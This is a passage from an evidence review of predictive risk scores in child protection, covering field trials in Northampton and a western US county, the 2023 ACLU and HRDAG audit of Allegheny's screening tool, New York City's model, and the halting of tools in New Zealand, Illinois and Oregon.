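The Pennsylvania trial tested a risk score, apparently at a later stage. Northampton County commissioned its tool from the Auckland developers in 2021, when the county was receiving about 8,000 hotline calls a year. *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2021) described the tool as a support for "frontline decisions". *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of the tool in child protection investigations, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors got the usual case records for every family and a risk score for some families, chosen at random.

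In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Jason Baron, who also led the Michigan research on unequal placement, said the score nudges the supervisor and the caseworkers to pay particular attention to a family, "but not in any prescriptive way". A high score means that the model predicts a removal within two years, not that the child should be removed now.

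Access to the score still led to more foster-care placements and more services among children with the highest predicted risk, while little changed for children at lower risk. Families with scores also had fewer later referrals, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. They conclude that scores can improve targeting while people still make the decisions.

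The fall in referrals is encouraging, but part of it may be due to foster placements, if the scores led to more of them. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbor would have reported, so referrals would fall even if nobody had become better at recognizing danger. More services could raise referrals, since they bring more professionals into a home, and professionals make most reports. Separating these effects would require knowing whether referrals also fell among children who stayed at home, and whether the children had fewer injuries. The Colorado trial is more convincing on this point because it counted injuries wherever the child was living.

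The rise in placements in Northampton shows that a score can affect which children enter care when people see it during an investigation. It also makes a feedback loop more likely, because the model predicts removal, which its scores now influence. Allegheny reduces that risk by hiding the score from investigators. The extra placements may have been justified, since supervisors may have caught real dangers they would otherwise have missed.

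Los Angeles County began a similar pilot for investigation supervisors in 2021. The advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures says children became safer there without more placements or wider racial gaps, but it gives no figures for the pilot and cites no study.

### Morning meetings and afternoon meetings

Teams in a large county in the western United States began using a risk score in December 2021, but because of a software fault, the county's case system could display it only in morning meetings, so afternoon teams worked without it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this fault in place of random assignment to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one referral. Vaithianathan is one of the tool's developers.

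As in the larger Colorado trial, the model predicted removal within two years and did not use the current allegation. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to review up to four referrals. They could close a referral, send it for a formal investigation or choose a gentler assessment that makes no formal finding. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to choose the gentler assessment more often. They found no such effect for high-risk families, and report that the effects faded over time even though staff consulted the tool more often.

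The evidence for this is much weaker than one would expect from the number of records. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences comparison of morning and afternoon meetings. But the time stamps were too unreliable to show which meetings before the launch took place in the morning and which in the afternoon, and the paper's discussion of its limitations states that such a design was impossible. The main regressions use only 6,845 records.

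Without the earlier comparison, any lasting difference between mornings and afternoons could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. There were such differences. After the launch, morning teams sent 48 percent of children for some kind of investigation and afternoon teams sent 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. Reports from medical staff were more common in the afternoon, and reports from relatives were more common in the morning. If scores reduced investigations, one would expect the morning rate to be lower, not higher.

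The results depend a good deal on the regression used. With all the adjustments, use of the tool is associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in investigations of low-risk referrals, one category above the lowest. For the lowest category, the same regressions show 6 points more formal investigations and 8 points fewer gentle assessments, which conflicts with the paper's summary. A separate analysis of 22,792 records measures the effect of having the tool available, whether or not anyone used it. In that analysis, the low-risk effect mostly disappears and investigations of high-risk families increase. It would be unwise to base policy on any one of these estimates. The study is better evidence that any effect of the scores was small.

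The fading is plausible, though the paper has no monthly estimates to show it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the model and no longer needed its score, or may have got used to glancing at the score and carrying on as before. In the larger Colorado trial, harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample. It did not fall for those who entered last, but the researchers had little time to observe them, so it is unclear from this trial whether the benefit lasts.

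A smaller finding is relevant to the design of the screen, which colored risk categories from green to red. Children just above the cutoff between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, although their estimated risks were nearly the same. Most other cutoffs showed no similar jump. Nobody had told the teams that red meant "investigate", but some apparently took it that way.

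Haim and Vaithianathan reach the opposite conclusion to Grimon and Mills about defaults. Since free use of the score changed so little, they suggest that agencies consider investigating high-scoring referrals by default unless the team records a reason not to. In support, they show that the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the teams weren't trying to predict removals two years ahead, and they knew what the caller had said.

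### Tools used during investigations in 121 counties

Single-county studies do not show whether a tool would have the same effects elsewhere. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) did not use random assignment, but it covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties that had adopted risk tools by 2019. All of these counties used the tools during investigations, not at the hotline. The most common tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within 12 months. A score above 50 percent usually leads the caseworker to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor to review the file independently.

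To estimate the effect, Eiermann matched each investigation after a county adopted a tool with similar earlier ones in the same county, involving children of the same race, sex and history. Agencies confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often once they had a tool. The decrease was concentrated among low-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. Confirmations did not change significantly for White children, and they rose for high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within a year, the outcome that the most widely used tool predicts and is meant to help prevent.

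These results complicate the argument that risk tools must deepen racial inequality and the claim that they are harmless to poor families. The results are less certain than they would seem from the number of investigations. There were no untreated counties for comparison, so a new state policy or a general decline in confirmations could look like an effect of the tool, even though the analysis adjusts for a steady trend, funding and poverty. States also usually set one adoption date for all their counties, so with only eight states, the study has far fewer than 121 independent tests. The effects varied across counties, so the average may not describe any particular one.

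### Why scores raised placements in one trial and not the other

Northampton's supervisors placed more high-scoring children in foster care, while the larger Colorado trial found no change in removals. The two results may not conflict, because the Colorado trial could have missed a moderate rise in placements. Only about 2 percent of the Colorado children entered care during the trial, or fewer than 50 in each group. A 15 percent change would have meant about seven children, and Grimon and Mills calculate that they had roughly a one in five chance of detecting it.

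If there was a real difference, the stage of the decision is the most likely reason. A hotline team can only decide whether to send an investigator. That investigator doesn't know the score, and only about 3 percent of the children investigated in the Colorado county enter care within 90 days. A supervisor of an investigation is much closer to the decision to remove a child. A score that predicts removal is also more relevant to that decision than to whether a teacher's report of bruises meets the legal standard for a visit. Eiermann's results fit this explanation, since they also link tools used during investigations to more confirmed maltreatment among high-risk children.

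The agencies may also have differed in how freely they could act. Law, money and staff time kept the number of investigations in Colorado nearly fixed, so to help one family, the teams usually had to close another's referral. In Northampton, the score was meant to add scrutiny to the riskiest cases. The trials also differ in state, staff and population, so comparing the two can't isolate one cause. A county could test for the cause by assigning scores at random at both stages and measuring injuries as well as placements.

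An agency that wants better screening without affecting removals would do well to withhold the score from investigators, as Colorado did. One that believes it is leaving children in dangerous homes might prefer Northampton's arrangement, but it would need evidence that the additional children placed in care were better off, and fewer later referrals are only indirect evidence of that.

### What small numbers of Black children can show

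Among children with below-median scores in the larger Colorado trial, teams without access to the scores investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. Their rate for low-scoring Black children was significantly lower, in the statistical sense, than that of teams without access. This resembles the fall in investigations of low-risk cases after Allegheny adopted its tool.

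But the trial included only 170 Black children, less than 4 percent of the sample. Splitting them by score and access to the tool makes four groups, the smallest with 23 children. In a group of that size, chance can easily move an investigation rate by 20 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is even greater because a team makes one decision for a whole household, and at the trial's average of about 1.7 children per referral, 23 children would come from around 14 households.

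The size of the 60-point gap is a reason for caution. Teams investigated about 30 percent of all children at almost every score, so a gap that wide would mean they investigated roughly 90 percent of low-scoring Black children. For Black children of all scores in the control group, the gap was only 20 points. A few families with serious allegations could have raised the low-scoring group's rate by chance, and the tool would then get credit for narrowing a gap that was never typical of the county. Across all 170 Black children, the investigation rate was 13 points lower when teams had access to scores, a difference that chance could easily produce.

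It is even harder to tell whether the change was safe. Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whose families now faced fewer investigations. But at the average rate, 23 children would have about four injury visits during the whole follow-up, and the trial could not have reliably detected a doubling to about eight.

The results for larger groups are somewhat firmer. Without scores, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps had more harmful hospital visits than others. With scores, these gaps shrank by half or more, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the groups combined, which the researchers traced to their misuse of a software command. The researchers also calculated what someone with no prior view on whether scores would widen or narrow the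 gaps should conclude from the data. That person could mostly rule out a widening for ethnicity, sex and income, but the data on race were too limited to do so.

Northampton's finding of "no evidence" of wider racial gaps should be read with the same caution, because placements are rare and measuring a racial gap in a rare outcome requires data on a great many families. Even the 2026 Allegheny study, which had many times more referrals, could estimate the tool's effect on the gap in removals only imprecisely.

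The western county had the large sample that the trials lacked. About 22,000 of its 130,000 records (17 percent) concerned Black children, but Haim and Vaithianathan did not estimate the tool's effect by race, and the broken time stamps would have made any estimate hard to trust. A randomized trial in a county of that size could show whether using scores reduces investigations of low-risk Black families without leaving their children in more danger.

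## The 2023 civil liberties audit: poverty, disability and the right to contest a score

The field trials measured what happened when staff could see a model's scores, without questioning its design. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyzes data for human rights work, examined how the developers had built the AFST. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, they argue that choices the developers treated as technical, such as how to display a score or which databases to use, are policy decisions.

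The county gave the auditors de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, nearly the same data the developers had used for version 2, along with the weights of several versions of the model. The audit focuses on V2.1, the auditors' name for a slight update of version 2 that was in use in July 2021. Because the auditors had its training data, they could leave out some of the records, retrain the model and see which families' scores changed. The county was using version 3 by the time the audit was published, so the results describe an older model, although the auditors believe several of the same design choices carried over. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply by publication.

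### Twenty scores and one score per family

An AFST score ranks a child's estimated chance of placement against a fixed comparison group, the developers' test records from 2010 to 2014. A child who scored 20 in 2021 had an estimated chance that would have been in the top 5 percent of those records.

Comparing children with a fixed set of old records affects who gets flagged. Suppose that in those records a score of 18 started at a 25 percent chance of placement, and 15 percent of children were above that threshold. If the county's databases later held longer histories for most families, 20 percent of children might be above it, and all of them would be screened in by default. Ranking children afresh each year would keep the figure at 15 percent. If the county showed the estimated chance instead of a rank, it would have to state and defend the chance at which investigation becomes the default.

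The auditors' main example of the household rule is a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the 5-year-old. The screener sees only the 18, or the label "high risk", and the county investigates by default. If the tool showed the alleged victim's score instead, the screener would see a 5 and no default would apply. If it showed all three scores, the screener would see that the high one belonged to a teenager the caller had not mentioned. As the auditors describe the rule, the high scorer doesn't have to be under 16, so a 17-year-old's score can trigger the default for a 5-year-old sibling.

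There are good reasons to score every child on a referral, not only the alleged victim. County staff have to assess every child, and the developers called the labeling of one child as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". An investigator who visits about the 5-year-old will also meet the 15-year-old, who may be the one in danger. But these reasons do little to justify hiding every score except the highest.

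The household rule also widened the racial gap. When individuals were scored separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. Under the county's household rule, 33 percent of Black households would have been labeled high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. The auditors counted a household as Black if the data recorded anyone on the referral as Black. Black households also had higher scores than non-Black households of the same size, so larger families don't explain the gap. It did grow with household size, however, and on referrals with five or more individual records, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others.

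The developers mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children. The auditors tested it with one score or label per household, which was closer to how the county used it, and sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences.

### Records from jail, probation and mental health treatment

The county's stated aim was to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". The auditors object that the extra information is spread very unevenly. These are the shares of households in the 2010 to 2014 referrals in which someone had ever had a record of each kind:

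| Type of record | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

(V2.1 did not use all of the public benefits variables.)

The auditors then retrained the model without some of these records. Removing the juvenile probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, a difference of two correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000. Removing the behavioral health data, or all the variables that record whether something had *ever* happened, made just as little difference. Removing all three sets together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

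The choice matters much more to families with a probation record. Without the probation data, the share of them labeled high risk would have fallen by over 10 percent. Other families would presumably have taken most of their places, since a fixed share of children scores 18 or more. The similar AUC suggests that the new group would have included about as many children who later entered care, but the AUC covers the whole scale and might not reflect a loss of accuracy among the highest scores, where the default applies.

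Only three behavioral health variables had any weight in V2.1. Two recorded whether the alleged victim or the alleged perpetrator had any history in the behavioral health system, and the third counted the days since a parent last used its services. The auditors found people in the data who matched on every variable except the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health history, and those with the history scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where the county investigates by default.

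These results matter for policy because accuracy can't settle which model to use if two models predict placement about equally well but flag different families. Someone has to decide which families should face more investigations, and in Allegheny the developers made much of that decision when they chose the variables. *Not magic*, a March 2023 Associated Press (AP) investigation by Ho and Burke, gives what may be the best evidence for this. When the same developers built a tool for Los Angeles County, they left out criminal history and ZIP codes because residents feared the tool would harden racial bias, but they kept both kinds of data in the Allegheny tool.

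The developers told the AP that they publish the fields and methods behind every model in full use. They said only that the variable-selection cutoff they had once called "rather arbitrary" concerned their exploration of some 800 variables more than five years earlier. Allegheny County's web page on the tool describes a process of several years that included community engagement and an ethical review, so the public had some involvement. But a county can publish a list of variables without asking residents whether a probation record from 15 years ago should count. The auditors acknowledge that the older checklists involve similar choices and call for research on those too.

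Removing the records would also narrow the racial gap only modestly. Without the "ever" variables, the gap on the largest referrals fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The remaining variables evidently carry much of the same information, which is also why the AUC barely changed.

### Records that never expire

The AFST counts some events over fixed periods, so a referral stops counting as recent after a year and a half at most. An "ever" variable has no time limit, so once it changes from 0 to 1, nothing the family does can change it back.

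In an invented example, a mother spent two nights in the county jail at 19 on a charge that prosecutors dropped. Her partner had been on juvenile probation. At 24 she got treatment for depression through Medicaid, and that year two people reported the family. Suppose the model starts at −3, adds 0.5 for each of the three old records and adds 1 for the recent referrals. The AFST's formula converts the total, −0.5, into a 38 percent chance of placement.

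Ten years later she has a steady job and private insurance, and nobody has called about the family since. Then a neighbor reports that her son is home alone after school. The recent referrals no longer count, but the old records still add 1.5, so the total is −1.5 and the chance is 18 percent. A family living the same way without those records would have a total of −3 and a chance of 5 percent. If the minimum chance for a score of 18 is 17 percent, her family still gets an investigation by default. If the records expired after seven years, her family would get the same score as the other family.

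The ACLU says that such parents are "forever seen as riskier to their children". A defender of the model could answer that a woman who has been in jail may, on average, still face a higher chance of losing her child ten years later, so old records may help with prediction. The county replies that the algorithm only uses data its workers can already look up. However, a screener who looks up the jail record can also see that it is old and that prosecutors dropped the charge, and give it no weight. The auditors' retraining suggests that the county could drop the "ever" variables with almost no loss of accuracy.

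Families in Allegheny County can't contest any of this, because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the score. Robin Frank, who represents parents there, told the Associated Press in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Erin Dalton, who then directed the county's Department of Human Services, said she opposed giving parents their scores because it might discourage them from seeking services. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the screeners, was torn about sharing scores, mainly because the tool is so complex. In Colorado, Douglas County, which used a similar tool, said it would give scores to families who asked, and a manager in Larimer County, which was still testing one, said it was unethical not to share them.

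The county reasonably argues that a score used only at the hotline shouldn't become evidence in court. But keeping scores secret also removes a check on errors. During the two and a half years of the scoring fault, no parent could have noticed that a score was too high.

### Poverty and public records

Virginia Eubanks objects to the data as a whole. Her book *Automating Inequality* argues, according to Cheng and colleagues' summary, that tools like the AFST "oversample the poor". Families who pay for services privately leave the county few records that could count against them. Noel likewise told the Associated Press that he expected the families his office deals with to score higher than White middle-class families because the data come from public systems.

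The 2018 audit by Chouldechova and colleagues provides a partial test of whether missing records made better-off families' scores too low. If so, better-off children who scored 15 should have entered foster care more often than poor children with the same score. The researchers compared children by poverty status and found no strong sign of this. Their result is evidence against the narrow claim that the AFST exaggerates poor children's chance of placement relative to other children's.

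The test is limited, though, because it covered only children whom the county had investigated. The auditors' figures suggest that few of them came from well-off homes, since at least 80 percent of referred households had some record of public benefits. The comparison was therefore mostly between poor families and somewhat less poor ones. The test also treated placement as the true measure of danger to a child. A family with money can hire a lawyer or a nanny and so avoid a removal that a poor family in the same situation could not. If that happens often, the score will match the placement rates of both groups but still understate the danger to better-off children.

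The test also can't address Eubanks's wider complaint that people who rely on public help must accept more scrutiny in return. Dalton told the Associated Press in 2022 that the county was considering adding data from private insurers. The records would then cover families more evenly, but more families would be monitored.

### Parents with disabilities

The objection about public records is strongest for people with disabilities, because many of them depend on public services and federal law protects them from discrimination. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, report that versions of the AFST used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities and low incomes. The county replied that such data are "predictive of the outcomes"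 and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It also said it used the benefit data partly because children with disabilities are more likely to be abused or neglected. It had updated the model several times, sometimes removing these variables.

Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the AP there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates, although child welfare agencies deal with them disproportionately often. A 2012 federal report found that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody in as many as 80 percent of cases. If LaLiberte is right, a diagnosis may predict removal because agencies are quicker to remove these parents' children. That prejudice would make the data predictive, so the county's answer that they are predictive would not address the objection.

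*Not magic* describes Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple near Pittsburgh. Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke, and Lauren has an attention disorder that affects her memory. In 2021, during a shortage of baby formula, their infant daughter stopped taking her bottles. They took her to the emergency room on their pediatrician's advice, and she recovered over several weeks, but the county then placed her in foster care. When a social worker asked Andrew how often he fed her, he said twice a day, counting only his own turns and not the feedings that other relatives handled.

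Nobody outside the county knows the Hackneys' score or whether it affected their case. A dehydrated baby in hospital would have alarmed most screeners even without a model, and the county's rule on children under 4 would probably have led to a home visit anyway. According to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If so, the score had reached someone who the county says should never see it, and who could affect the family long after the hotline call.

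### The Justice Department's inquiry

Frank filed a civil rights complaint for the Hackneys in the fall of 2022. Two people told Ho and Burke that Justice Department lawyers, citing the AP's earlier reporting, had encouraged them to file complaints about the tool. In January 2023 the county said it had not heard from the department. Frank says a formal investigation opened the next month, and in March the AP reported that federal lawyers planned to interview the family.

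The legal argument is based on the Americans with Disabilities Act. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the act bars state and local governments from using screening tools or eligibility criteria that single out people with disabilities. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or by computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. She also stressed that the tool is only advisory.

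Her reply is a strong argument against replacing the AFST with a checklist, but a weaker defense of particular variables. A variable that records whether a mother ever used the behavioral health system doesn't distinguish a parent in crisis from one who got help and recovered. A caseworker can ask how a mother's depression affects her care of her baby. The auditors also found that a model without the behavioral health data was about as accurate, so the county would have trouble showing that it needs that data.

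No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public. In a separate case, the Justice Department (2024) found in December 2024 that Arizona's Department of Child Safety had discriminated against parents with disabilities, in one instance over concerns "based on stereotypes and speculation" rather than anything specific the mother had done. Anyone making a similar complaint about a statistical model would have to argue that a weight in its formula is a stereotype, and it is still unsettled whether that argument would succeed.

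HRDAG's own account of its work, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, goes further than the evidence. The title says the bias was confirmed, but the text says only that the analysis showed the tool *could* be discriminating against parents with disabilities. The text also lists race among the factors in the score, although the AFST has no race variable. The audit is more careful and says its accuracy figures were not meant to decide whether the tool is fair.

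### What affected families and workers said

Researchers had asked affected people about such tools before the audit. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) presented results from a study that Chouldechova published with Brown and colleagues in 2019. In one scenario, a young mother was offered help such as home visits, and participants approved. But when the offer came with a statement that mothers like her have a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, participants saw it as a threat, and as a greater threat when the stated chance was 4 in 5. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool in this setting.

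This makes it harder to say what a county should tell families. A parent who learns that she scored 19 might spot an error in her records, but she might also conclude that asking for help is dangerous, which was Dalton's worry. Withholding the score doesn't prevent that fear, however. Some of Frank's clients had asked her whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and she could not tell them.

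Chouldechova's presentation distinguishes fair outcomes from fair procedures, adequate explanations and respectful treatment by officials. Most research on the AFST measures outcomes. A tool could narrow racial gaps even if the procedures are unfair, the explanations are inadequate and officials treat people disrespectfully.

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), by Logan Stapleton and colleagues, is a qualitative study of people affected by these systems. As the ACLU summarizes it, families and others who deal with the AFST were worried about racial bias and about how the county used and oversaw the tool, and they had no clear way to have those concerns addressed. Many of their suggestions were for changes unrelated to models, including better hiring and training for workers, changes to state law and a different relationship between the agency and the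 community.

When the AP asked about disability data in early 2023, the county said it was "not aware of any concerns" about those variables from past evaluations or community feedback. That may be literally true, since the auditors describe the concerns in the 2022 study as broader. But people can hardly object to particular variables if they don't know which ones the county uses.

### New York City's model

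In May 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates abuse and neglect, introduced a risk model that few families have heard of. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual disclosure that city law requires, explains that the model runs on day 10 of an investigation and that each case takes the score of its highest-scoring child. The model has no role at the hotline. ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year. A quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them, and the model selects those with the highest scores.

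The model predicts "severe harm", which the city defines as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The label suggests something more serious than the definition requires. Still, this outcome measures danger more directly than foster care placement does, and it excludes neglect, the category in which officials are most likely to mistake poverty for bad parenting. But it still depends partly on how closely people watch a family, because an allegation is substantiated only if someone calls again and a caseworker decides it is true.

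The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) drew on an internal audit that the outlet obtained through a public records request. The version described in the audit used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings and the caretaker's mental and physical health. ACS's analysts acknowledged that the training data probably contained some systemic bias and that geography might partly stand in for race. They also wrote that the predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. Even so, the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier criteria did, such as a child under one or a caretaker who misused drugs.

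ACS retrained the model in 2025, partly because its policies had changed since it collected the original data. According to the city's disclosure, it trained the new version on about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. The disclosure also says the model uses only ACS's own records, such as past investigations and time in foster care, so unlike the AFST it doesn't draw on data from a jail or a public clinic. The disclosure doesn't list the variables, so it is unclear whether they still include neighborhood and mother's age. It says that no family appears in both the training and the test data for two of ACS's other models, but it doesn't say this about the retrained model. Overlapping families were the main reason the AFST's first accuracy figures were too high.

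The disclosure says that ACS does not share scores with investigators or the reviewers. ACS also doesn't tell families or their lawyers that the model flagged a case, according to The Markup. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the case files her office receives suggests that such a tool exists. A critical 2026 essay in Defector reports ACS's position that public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only determine which cases its staff look at first.

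Withholding the scores from staff reduces the risk that a number will influence their judgment of a family. But reviewers can tell investigators to interview more relatives, call in outside experts or consult the agency's lawyers, so a flag can change what happens to a family even if no one sees the score. A spokeswoman told The Markup that ACS had not studied whether the extra reviews affect removals, and that it could not feasibly run an experiment to find out. Northampton County ran a randomized trial at a similar stage. Because ACS has room to review only 3,000 cases, it could choose at random which cases just above and just below its cutoff to review, then compare what happened to the children in the reviewed and unreviewed cases.

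## Decisions to stop, and rules for continued use

Governments in New Zealand, Illinois and Oregon have each stopped a child protection model or a study of one. The officials responsible gave different reasons, and only those in Illinois said that the model predicted badly. Allegheny County kept its tool and wrote rules for using it.

### New Zealand's halted study

In 2012 the New Zealand government proposed a model that would score children soon after birth, before anyone had reported a concern about them. Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the AFST's development, had built a prototype with colleagues. *Predictive Modelling*, a question-and-answer document from the Ministry of Social Development, gives results from a test on old records. It estimates that of the 5 percent of newborns with the highest scores, 7 in 10 would be reported to the child protection agency by age 10, and 4 in 10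 would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment.

In November 2014 officials proposed testing the model on current data. They would score about 60,000 children born in 2015, follow them for two years and see whether the high-scoring ones came to the authorities' attention. Families would get only the services they would have had anyway. An independent safety board could have required agencies to step in for a child at very high risk.

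A scientific reason for not acting on the scores was that, as with California's checklist, help that worked would have made the model look less accurate than it was. A test on old records avoids this problem, but it can't show whether agencies could link their data quickly enough to use a model day to day, which the study was also meant to find out.

The incoming minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study. "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats," she wrote on the briefing papers, according to McLean in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, a newspaper report based on official documents. According to the ministry, she thought it was too great an ethical risk to produce scores in real time and then do nothing beyond the usual services. This was an objection to the study's design, and the ministry's account doesn't mention accuracy or racial bias as a reason. Emily Keddell,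 a social work professor, did raise racial bias, finding that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families.

The decision is often dated to 2015 because Tolley's note became public that July. The Associated Press later reported that the government scrapped the plan after documents revealed her opposition, but the government had scrapped it before the documents became public.

The chief executives overseeing the work had also raised concerns about the study's ethics and timing. A working group had advised against using the model to refer newborns until services had room for them and there was better evidence that referral would help. The Children's Commissioner told RNZ (*Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015) that he didn't believe an ethics committee would have approved the study. The ministry withdrew its application before any committee ruled on it.

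The ministry had commissioned two opposing reviews for that committee. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, called the research largely an "excuse for inaction" on poverty and the other causes of abuse. Aron Shlonsky, a social work professor, found the proposal compelling and thought a model could reduce individual bias, but he warned that the effort would be in vain unless effective services followed the prediction.

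In December 2014, a month after Tolley's decision, the New Zealand government agreed to test a model on referrals, the stage at which Allegheny uses the AFST. It planned to give some social workers past cases with a score and some training, give others the same cases without either, and compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel. Only eight of the 20 planned cases were for the test itself, which was enough to find problems with the training but hardly enough to measure whether scores improve decisions.

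### Illinois and the 100 percent scores

Illinois used a version of Rapid Safety Feedback, the most common tool in the 121-county study. Its makers, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology, gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. In December 2017 the state's child welfare director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. She said it had not predicted any of the bad cases.

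The scores had also overwhelmed caseworkers. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that, according to state records, more than 4,100 children had been assigned at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years, including 369 with a 100 percent chance. Meanwhile, 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, who had not received a high-risk score, was found dead in her home after at least 10 investigations.

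The percentages can't have been real probabilities. If 4,100 children each had a 90 percent chance of being killed or seriously injured, about 3,700 of them would be. The federal government estimated that 1,770 children died from abuse and neglect in the whole country in 2024. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but 3,700 is still an implausible total for the flagged children in Illinois alone. Eckerd said that the score only showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and serious harm, and that it regretted the wording.

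Eckerd Connects also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years. Staff might have been able to manage a list of that size if they had understood it as the cases to review first. Eckerd recommends that experienced reviewers trained on the model, not frontline caseworkers, use the scores.

Missed deaths are weaker evidence against a model than they seem. A tool that flags 3 percent of children, including 30 percent of those who later die, does ten times better than chance but still misses 70 percent of the deaths. Judging the Illinois tool would require knowing how many of the children who were killed or badly hurt had high scores, and neither Walker nor Eckerd gave that figure in their statements.

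Poor data probably explains some of the tool's failure on the state's records. In two of the death cases, the Tribune found many data entry errors, and the tool had not linked investigations of a child to those of siblings or other adults in the home. Eckerd blamed the state's data for the results.

The contract may have made the program easier to drop, though Walker did not give this as a reason. State inspectors found in a July 2017 report that the department had wrongly classified the no-bid deal as a grant, according to a Tribune passage quoted in a reader's comment under Miller's post. After dropping the program, the department set out to link its investigations better and considered asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Seven other states were still using versions of the tool.

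### Oregon's withdrawal

The AFST inspired Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which hotline workers began using in 2018. The Oregon tool used only child protection records and included a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. In an email to staff on May 19, 2022, the state said it had decided after "extensive analysis" to stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in who gets investigated.

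A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, said Oregon was dropping the algorithm because it couldn't be used with the new screening process the state was adopting, which was based on the Structured Decision Making checklist. He would not explain why the state preferred the checklist or describe the disparities behind the change, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022).

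The announcement came 20 days after the Associated Press reported that the AFST had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had also contacted the department about racial bias after reading the story. No official said the coverage prompted the decision, though it may have affected the timing. Sunderland said the department had been considering a change for a long time, and 20 days would be very short for an extensive analysis and the choice of a new screening process.

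The Allegheny figures were weak evidence about Oregon's tool because the two models used different data and the figures came from a simulation of the first AFST. Judging whether Oregon was right to drop the tool requires comparing the state's racial gaps and missed cases under the tool with those under the checklist.

### The ethics review in Allegheny

Before launching the AFST, Allegheny County asked two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley, to review the tool's ethics. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) call the ethical questions "essentially and unavoidably comparative" because screeners will make decisions, and mistakes, with or without a model. A model that wrongly flags some families may still be better than screeners who wrongly flag more.

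They also thought it mattered that the county would score a family only after someone had called. The call gives the agency some reason to look, and screeners were already entitled to see the records. Neither justification applies to a model that scores every newborn, like the one proposed in New Zealand.

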